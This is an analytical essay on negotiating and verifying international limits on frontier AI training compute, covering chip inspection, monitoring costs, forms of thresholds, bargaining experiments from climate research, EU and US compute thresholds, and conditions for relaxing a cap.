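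Accurate figures don't remove other reasons for wanting more, as the "missile gap" shows. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellites in 1957, American officials argued for years about how fast it was building missiles. A retrospective CIA account (1975) attributes the dispute to a major information gap, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. The United States turned out to be ahead, but it kept building missiles. According to a National Security Archive collection on the period (2021), neither superpower wanted to be inferior and both sought an advantage.

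### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This needs access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

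Large data centres are fairly easy to find, partly because of their cooling equipment and power use, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of verification to fail if the compute needed for a violation keeps falling.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of its work and inspectors check the record, for example by rerunning part of the work. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

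A data centre with 20,000 H100s, each performing about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (roughly half its rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training), can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of these, about 1.3 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained, which is above the lowest ceiling among the treaty proposals, 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the highest, 10²⁷ FLOP, unexplained operations at this rate would take more than 60 years to add up to a violation, but less than eight months in a country with 100 such data centres. The margin a rival asks for should therefore depend on the ceiling and the number of chips as well as on the inspectors' accuracy.

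To check capabilities, inspectors have to know that they are testing the right model and that the test will not leak either side's secrets. Some AI chips have protected areas that could be restricted to code both sides had approved, though Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Inspectors would also need tests that measure the right things, and Scher and Thiergart think such tests may remain unavailable for many important properties.

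Research progress is probably the hardest to check, because a better training method can fit in a short document. Interviews and whistleblowers may reveal it, but inspectors can't count it as they count chips. The uncertainty could also be large. If B fears that A's methods are secretly six months ahead of its own, then at the rate of improvement cited earlier, it has to assume that A's 40 units can do as much as about 69 of its own. B would then want a margin of about 73%, even if inspectors had counted every chip correctly.

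| What an agreement limits | Main ways to check it | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and large data centres | Counting on site, tracking production, satellite images | Undeclared chips and small sites |
| Training runs | Records of chip use, partial re-runs, power and network measurements | Operations that the records do not explain |
| Capabilities | Agreed tests on a verified copy of the model | Whether the tests measure the right things |
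| Research progress | Interviews and whistleblowers | How good the other side's methods are |

### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data chips exchange, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

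The layers are largely independent, so several imperfect ones can add up to a good system. If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could start with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers need substantial further research before a government could rely on them against a determined state.

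By 2026 some simple tools were ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and considers cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of power use deployable now. Software that recognizes AI training from such signals has reached 95% accuracy, but the operators were cooperating. The mechanisms that treaties need most, such as a meter inside the chip that counts operations, are the least mature. The study cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If the firms had started in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

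Devices outside the chip might arrive sooner, because technicians could add some of them to existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record the data flowing in and out of a group of chips in a way both sides could trust. In June the design was still schematic, and it does not address undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors, and governments have often refused to let a rival's inspectors in.

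### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors may learn more than whether a state is keeping its promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

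Suppose B will sign only if it has at least a 70% chance of detecting a secret build-up by A. A believes any inspections with more than a 50% chance of success would also show B how to attack A's data centres or steal A's methods. No level of inspection satisfies both, so there is no deal, even if both would be better off with limits. If inspections revealed only whether A was complying, then in the model the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

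A state can also do without inspections if its own spies and satellites are good enough. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why governments between the world wars limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign agents could watch. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so France insisted on inspections for any limits on air and land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its military stocks were, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

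Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. If A kept inspectors out of its data centres to protect its methods, B could make the same mistake and ask for a larger margin.

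The United States and the Soviet Union compromised on inspections before signing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later limited some of the most intrusive inspections to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.

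For AI, the trade-off should be mildest for counting chips, since an inspector can do that without seeing a model or its code. It should be more severe for re-running training work, which exposes the code and data a company most wants to protect. It should be most severe for research progress, because a full account of a laboratory's methods would let a rival copy them. The limits easiest to accept may therefore leave out the advances each side fears most. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could re-run work in a small data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, but they admit it would be hard to create.

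A strict ceiling could also require inspections that a looser one would not. Coe and Vaynman note that a state allowed 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Similarly, if A and B may each have 50 units, 5 hidden units give the cheater a 10% advantage. If each may have only 5, the same 5 hidden units double the cheater's strength.

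Coe and Vaynman support their theory with varied cases, but earlier writers gave secrecy less weight and saw domestic politics as the most important obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are hard to satisfy mainly because governments refuse inspections intrusive enough to convince them. Vaynman has since written more about domestic politics. Her 2026 book, as summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

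### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Resources, as well as secrecy, may limit inspections. Gan calculates how long two countries would keep paying to monitor a pause, using the estimates cited earlier of how fast a follower could catch up. In the main example, both stop improving their AI systems for 36 months, and the follower is six months behind the leader. Safety research continues, and computing power keeps doubling every six months.

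If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, the leader would have 12 months to find out and respond before the follower caught up. If the follower resumed after 18 months of growth in computing power, the leader would have only 7.1 months, although the gap in capability would be the same.

Each country then decides whether cheating is worthwhile. In Gan's example, a pause that both respect is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1.0. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other country does not respond in time. If it does respond in time, the two are back in a race. With P as the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth an average of

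1.0P + 3.2(1 − P) = 3.2 − 2.2P.

This falls to 2.5 when P is about 32%, so inspectors need at least a 32% chance of detecting a cheater in time. Achieving that in 7 months takes more work than in 12, and the cost rises in proportion.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that. The table shows how this gain shrinks as monitoring costs rise.

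| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would rather race than pay it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8. The model stops there because the planned end of the pause would then come before a cheater could catch up, and monitoring would still be affordable. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not start cooperating.

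A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original price, that monitoring would cost each country about 2.4, more than the 1.5 each gains, so there would be no agreement. At half the price, it would cost about 1.2, and an agreement could begin.

If B obtains compute equal to A's, A has less time to respond to cheating and more reason to insist on intrusive inspections. B might therefore make parity easier for A to accept by offering those inspections along with its demand. If B wants parity but refuses inspectors, A has good grounds to resist.

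Deterrence is also a modest standard, because a country that cheated despite a 32% chance of timely detection would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, a government would need about six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that would cost about 5.2 per country at Gan's baseline price.

Gan assumed the game's inputs, choosing the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and taking the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Modest changes to the inputs move the dates considerably. If the leader needed one month to restart its research, cooperation would hold only to month 14.8. The game also assumes a lower risk of catastrophe from racing than the simulation it draws on. With the simulation's risks, an agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that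 the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join in, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

In Gan's model, neither country can demand a larger share of compute, a longer lead or a lower ceiling, so the model cannot show whether better monitoring would make either of them demand less. One plausible extension would let the leader demand a larger lead as its time to respond shrank. The leader would then demand more halfway through an agreement, even if the follower had neither cheated nor demanded anything.

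Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it might reveal. Coe and Vaynman do the reverse, because they think inspections usually cost very little compared with weapons. If they are right and the same is true of AI, cooperation could last longer than in Gan's main example, and the fear of exposing secrets would be the more serious obstacle.

### When accurate figures encourage demands

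Verification can also give a party a reason to demand more. Suppose B thinks A has about 50 units, and inspectors then find 70. B can now ask for 70 units on grounds of parity, and can prove that it is behind. If B had thought A had 90, the same count would have lowered its claim. Whether accurate figures raise or lower a party's demand therefore depends partly on what that party believed before.

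Models of technology races find a similar split. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, competitors can gain speed by cutting corners on safety. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and take more risks to win if they learn that they are close. But *Racing to the precipice*, an earlier model of teams racing to build the first AI, finds that information increases the danger. Both models cover safety, not negotiating demands, but a government that learned it was only 5 units behind might well push harder for parity than one that learned it was 40 behind.

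A weaker state may want to keep its position secret, since a rival that overestimates it is more likely to offer good terms. President Dwight Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal would have let the superpowers photograph each other from the air, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet security at the time depended on hiding the country's relative weakness. A stronger state may want to publish its figures. Roswell Gilpatric, deputy secretary of defense in 1961, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and other officials gave speeches that year to make it known that the United States was ahead in missiles.

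It is unclear whether this publicity led Moscow to demand parity later. Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had, so the speeches mainly changed what everyone else knew. The best evidence that published figures can encourage a parity claim comes from negotiated terms. Senator Jackson could point to the missile totals of 1972, and Japanese critics of the naval treaties could point to the 60% ratio. Because these figures were negotiated, they are only indirect evidence of the effect an inspector's count would have.

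Accurate counting seems more likely to restrain demands than to raise them, at least between parties that want only parity. A new count can lead B to raise its claim from 50 to 70, but B then has no reason to ask for more unless A's holdings grow. Without an accurate count, B may add a margin for hidden chips, and that margin can grow with every reply. Counting mostly loses this advantage if A insists on a lead, because both sides will then use the figures to track who is ahead.

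Inspectors could also report less. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would reveal only whether a state was complying. If the limit were 50 units each, the monitor could confirm that B was below it without revealing whether B had 30 or 48. Critics in B would then have no official figure to compare with A's. But both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and keep everything else secret. A government might refuse to admit the monitor because it remembered that the CIA had infiltrated some of the inspection teams in Iraq. If B doubted the monitor's report that A was complying, it might ask for a margin again.

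## How the form of the threshold changes the response

Even if inspectors could count every chip correctly, A and B would still have to choose what kind of limit to set, and B's response to A depends partly on that choice. A limit of 60 units for A gives B a figure to claim for itself, while a limit on what AI systems can do is more likely to start an argument about how to test them.

### Six limits for the same two states

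A still has 70 units of permitted training compute and B has 30. The table gives an example of each of six forms of threshold, with the counterclaim it seems most likely to provoke.

| Form | A may have | B may have | Likely counterclaim | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | A asks for a ceiling of 70 | A's fear of a stronger B |
| Freeze | 70 | 30 | B asks for parity or time to catch up | A short term, or gains for B outside AI |
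| Ratio of 60:40 | 60 | 40 | B asks for 50:50, and C asks for B's share | A fixed total, or gains for B outside AI |
| Cut of 20% each | 56 | 24 | B asks A to cut more | A bigger cut by A |
| Capability trigger | 70 until it reaches the capability | 30 until it reaches the capability | A asks B to stop when A does | Help for whichever side has to stop first |
| Conditional offer | 50 if B accepts, otherwise 70 | 40 if it accepts, otherwise 30 | B asks for 50 too | A's readiness to withdraw the offer |

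The equal ceiling is the best of these for B, which could add 20 units while A gave up 20. It also leaves B with no higher figure to match, which is why Japan wanted a common upper limit for the largest navies in the 1930s. A would be the one to press for a higher ceiling, since a limit of 70 would let it keep everything it has. B would probably agree, and the two could then hold 140 units. But A could not regain its lead this way, because any increase would also go to B, and A has a good reason not to ask for a higher limit if it worries about what B could do with 70 units.

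A freeze preserves A's 40-unit lead, and B may rush to build before it takes effect. A could prevent that by proposing to count chips as of a past date, though B would still object to staying behind.

A fixed ratio lets both sides grow, but the gap between them grows too. If the total doubles from 100 to 200 units, a 60:40 split gives state A 120 and state B 80, and A's lead rises from 20 units to 40. B therefore has reason to contest the ratio before the total goes up. A third state can also ask for the same share as B, as France did when it compared its fleet with Japan's.

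An equal percentage cut lets each side say that it made the same sacrifice. With a 20% cut, A gives up 14 units and B gives up 6, which leaves A with more than twice as much as B. B may answer that the larger power should cut more. B may also build up before the count. If it reaches 40 units first, a 20% cut leaves it with 32, more than it has today, so setting the counting date in the past would help here as well.

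A capability trigger works differently because neither side receives a number of units. Suppose a developer must stop and pass safety tests once its AI can break into well-defended networks without help, and training such an AI now takes 80 units. Neither A nor B can train one yet. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, A will be able to in about six weeks and B in about 11 months. A would have to stop first, giving B about nine months to narrow the gap. A might therefore ask that both stop as soon as either reaches the trigger, but that would turn the trigger into a freeze on the day A reached it.

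In the conditional offer, A says it will come down to 50 if B accepts a limit of 40. A doesn't risk cutting alone, but it has revealed that it would accept 50, and B may ask for the same. A can reply that if B demands 50, A will walk away, leaving A at 70 and B at 30. That reply works only if B believes A would give up the deal. If both sides make offers and wait, nothing happens. Companies whose safety promises depend on what their rivals do may face the same problem.

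### One number for everyone

Economists have compared similar rules in experiments about climate cooperation. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) put students in groups of four and gave each player money they could put into a common fund. The players had different amounts and benefited differently from the fund. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each player did best by contributing nothing.

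Players first decided whether to take part in a negotiation, which lasted three minutes and followed one of three rules. Under one rule, each participant committed only to their own contribution. Under another, participants had to agree unanimously on a list of individual contributions. Under the third, the uniform rule, each participant proposed a single minimum contribution for all participants, and the lowest proposal bound them all.

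The results below are percentages of the contribution that would have been best for the group as a whole.

| What players negotiated | Commitment, enforced | Contribution, enforced | Contribution, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate individual commitments | 40% | 45% | 34% |
| A list tailored to each player | 33% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 73% | 83% | 52% |

The tailored lists did badly mainly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement. Each player preferred a list on which the others contributed more, and no list stood out as the obvious one to accept. When Schmidt and Ockenfels repeated the experiment with identical players, the difference disappeared, with contributions of 58% under the tailored rule and 57% under the uniform one. A single number therefore helped because the players were unequal, as A and B are.

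The uniform rule has matching built into it. A player who proposes a higher minimum also raises it for the others, unless one of them has proposed less. Nobody has to contribute more than they proposed. For a compute ceiling, the rule would bind both sides to the higher of their two proposals, since neither should have to accept a stricter limit than it asked for. If A proposed 60 and B proposed 45, each could have 60. A could not ask for more without giving B the same, so it would have no reason to ask for 80 just to stay ahead.

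Some of this may not apply to two rivals. Schmidt and Ockenfels's theory predicts that self-interested players will reach the best outcome only if at least three take part. If every unit in the fund returned 0.4 to each player, two players who each added a unit would each get back only 0.8, while three would each get back 1.2. A and B might gain more from each other's restraint than these players gain from each other's contributions if most of the danger comes from the two of them.

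A more serious difference is that no player in the experiment gained by finishing ahead of another. A leader that values its lead loses something under an equal ceiling even if both sides become safer. Schmidt and Ockenfels also chose the rule for each group, whereas A and B would have to bargain over which rule to use. A would probably favour the freeze and B the equal ceiling, so they could have much of their dispute before anyone proposed a number.

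*A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) bears on percentage cuts. Six players shared £100 and had to agree to keep no more than 60% of it in total. This limit fell by ten percentage points after every two rounds without agreement. In most groups, two "rich" players started with £30 each and four "poor" players with £10 each. In the first round, the rich players in these groups asked to keep 60% of their money on average, and the poor players 67%. The rich thus offered a somewhat bigger percentage cut than the poor, but the same cuts would still leave A with 42 units and B with 20.

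Restraint by one side led the other to ask for more. For each rich player who had kept to the target in the previous round, the poor raised their demands by nearly four percentage points. The rich responded to restraint by the poor in the same way, adding almost three points per player. This is the opposite of the reciprocal concessions that researchers found in arms-control talks. If B reacted like these players, A would do better to make a cut conditional than to cut first. But a player in a group of six can leave the remaining effort to several others, while B would know that only A could make up the difference if B asked for more.

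Governments could also announce their own limits and then judge each other's, much as they do for greenhouse gas emissions under the Paris Agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had five chips that were cheap to give up and 15 that were expensive. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone in it lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100. Players set a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end.

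The grades raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. In every version, players pledged less than the target and contributed less than they had pledged. When players graded each other at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without grades, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and the average risk of the loss fell from 84% to 62%. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, and those who pledged a lot sometimes did too.

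Rivals who review each other's AI limits might likewise announce stricter limits without becoming much more restrained. But two governments could punish a broken pledge more easily than five anonymous students, because each would know who had broken it and could respond by resuming its own development.

### Compute or capability

A compute threshold is a number, so a rival can easily copy or raise it. If A announces that it needs 60 units, B can demand 60 or 65 the same day, and newspapers can print the two figures side by side. A rule against AI that can break into well-defended networks without help is harder to outbid because it contains no number to raise, though B could still claim a right to build anything A has already built.

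Disputes over capability thresholds would more often concern the test, but the test can itself involve disputed numbers. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes an attempt to measure how well an AI system resists people who try to make it produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty based on such a test would have to specify how many people try, for how long, and how often they may succeed. The parties could bargain over each of those numbers.

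A test result can also depend on how much computation the model uses when it answers. A model that fails a test in an hour might pass it in a day. A could argue for a one-hour limit because that would keep its models below the trigger, and B could argue that a real attacker would wait a day. They would then disagree about whether A had broken the rule against dangerous AI, even though both accept the rule.

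Finke thinks capability limits would not, in principle, need conditions for relaxing them later, because they would address the danger directly. Examples might include a ban on AI that can copy itself without help or do a large share of today's intellectual work. But nobody has defined such capabilities in a way that developers can't get around. Governments may also want to permit some of them for economic reasons.

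Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes restraint harder under either kind of limit. In an experiment that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a simulated catastrophe usually contributed enough, while groups that knew only a wide range almost always fell short. When everyone knows the required amount and the group is about to reach it, a player who contributes too little causes the loss for everyone, including themselves. When players know only a wide range, contributing slightly less makes the loss only slightly more likely.

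Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation was likely when uncertainty about the threshold was small, but abruptly became unlikely once uncertainty passed a certain level. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* compares those results with a newer experiment and suggests that uncertainty may have to fall to between 10 and 30% of the threshold's value. Even then, groups did not reliably contribute enough to be safe.

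AI is far from meeting that standard, since even the proposed ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of up to a thousand. An exact treaty figure wouldn't solve the problem, because a state that went 5% over a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would break its promise but have little reason to think the extra 5% would cause a disaster.

The climate games also differ from a race between two states in what causes the catastrophe. In the games, it depends on the players' total contributions, so one player can make up for another who contributes too little. With AI, a single developer's largest training run might be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case B's restraint would not protect anyone from A.

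### Why a fixed number of operations ages

A fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models over time as training methods improve. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 now takes about four times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow. At the rate of improvement cited earlier, such a model would fit under their ceiling after about 15 months. They expect this problem, which is one reason they would also restrict research into better methods.

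A ceiling alone would probably not slow that research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements behind two well-known families of openly available models and estimates the computation used to develop each. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true totals were higher, but researchers under a cap would also have found ways to use less computation. The computation used per improvement has been rising quickly. If the trend continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and caps at that level might begin to slow progress.

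Even if A and B accept the same maximum size for a training run, A can run more than twice as many copies of an equally good model, because it has 70 units of chips and B has 30. As running more copies becomes more valuable, B has more reason to reopen the agreement and ask for a limit on chips too.

Suppose A and B each have a limit of 50 units of compute, and after a year those units can do what 150 did before. To hold capability steady, they would have to cut each limit to about 17. At the same rate, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ within two years. Much then depends on what happens if the parties cannot agree on a revision. If the old limit stays in force until both agree to change it, a side that wants a looser limit only has to refuse. If the limit falls automatically unless both agree to keep it, the side that wants a strict limit has the advantage.

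A formula could replace some of these negotiations, but the two sides might then argue about how fast methods had improved. The new limit would be 25 units if efficiency had doubled and 12.5 if it had quadrupled. B, which has just built up to 50 units, would have a reason to argue that efficiency had only doubled. A revision date known in advance also gives both sides time to prepare their claims and build data centres that a lower limit would leave idle.

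In *Part III*, the last part of a study of AI chips with built-in safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that states would have to renegotiate technical thresholds continuously. They are less worried about thresholds becoming outdated than this might suggest, because better methods also help the developers with the most compute. Those developers should therefore stay ahead, and could use their AI to build defences against weaker systems. An agreement would then have to cover only the most advanced systems at any given time, and its threshold could move with them.

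That argument works better for a threshold that triggers extra oversight than for one meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. It also depends on the leaders using their advantage to protect others. B might see a threshold that moves with the most advanced systems as one that moves with A.

### Legal triggers in Europe and the United States

A legal trigger, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in some American state laws, becomes outdated in the same way, but it gives rival states less to fight over because it doesn't divide a limited total among them.

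California's and New York's frontier AI laws use the same compute threshold as the 2023 federal order, which has since been revoked. The states appear to have copied the number, and neither was seeking permission to train larger models than someone else.

The European figure has met more resistance. France and Germany pushed to raise it, and *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, and other experts also supported a revision. They also wanted a procedure for rebutting the presumption of risk. A higher threshold would ease the burden on American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe too, so France and Germany were not asking for an advantage that others could then claim.

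The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its compute threshold when necessary, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that developers had probably trained many models above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown that less compute could produce frontier capabilities. The first development is a reason to raise the threshold, so that the rules cover only the most advanced models, while the second is a reason to lower it or rely more on capability tests. Regnier said that measures of capability should supplement the threshold, and that the EU's AI Office can already designate a model based on its capabilities.

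*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although developers were expected to take tens of models past it in the following months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect in July left the existing duties on general-purpose models in place. The Commission can revise the figure without a new law, yet it had hesitated for months. A and B would need each other's consent to change a threshold, and a change could affect their security as well as their companies' paperwork.

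### Bargaining over the way out

An agreement that limits AI also needs rules for loosening the limit, and the parties can bargain over those rules as they did over the limit itself. Finke considers a cap on training compute that NATO's members and China have accepted. A "relaxation condition" is a test that, once met, raises the cap. The earlier arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined mostly set out how a state may leave, and none specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty.

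The table gives Finke's ratings for several conditions. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability is how clearly the parties could tell that someone had met it. The last column lists points on which A and B could still disagree.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | What A and B could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | How long the term lasts |
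| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Which incidents count |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Which tests and experts to trust |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Who has to take part |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | What is extraordinary |

Each condition also gives someone a reason to manipulate it. Companies that want to resume training would try to satisfy the wording of the condition, whether or not they served its purpose. A group that wants to keep the cap could deliberately cause an AI incident. If the condition required a joint project with a particular state, that state could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

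A and B would probably want different conditions for ending the limit. Under a freeze, A stays ahead until the limit ends, so it can insist on strong proof of safety first, but B would prefer a fixed end date. Under an equal ceiling, B might be content to wait once it has caught up. A would then have more reason to seek an early end, particularly if its companies could expand faster than B's.

Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organization would propose relaxation conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Each party would have a say over conditions it considered too lax or too strict. But if the agreement ends unless both consent to extend it, a party that expects to do well in a race can demand better terms for staying. For example, B could grow from 30 units to 50 during five years under an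 equal ceiling, and would then have less to fear from failed talks than when it signed.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This right is mainly there in case a state outside the agreement might catch up, and Finke would omit it if there were no such state. Between two rivals, a short notice period favours whoever builds faster. If A could build a large data centre in four months and B needed 12, A would have a new one eight months before B. B would have good reason to demand a longer notice period, even if both had the same right to leave.

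The parties would also have to decide who benefits when one of them meets a safety condition. If A were the first to show that its models pass an agreed test, it could ask to train larger ones. If the cap rose only for A, B would probably demand the same increase. If it rose for both, B could train larger models before it had learned to make them safe, unless A also shared its methods.
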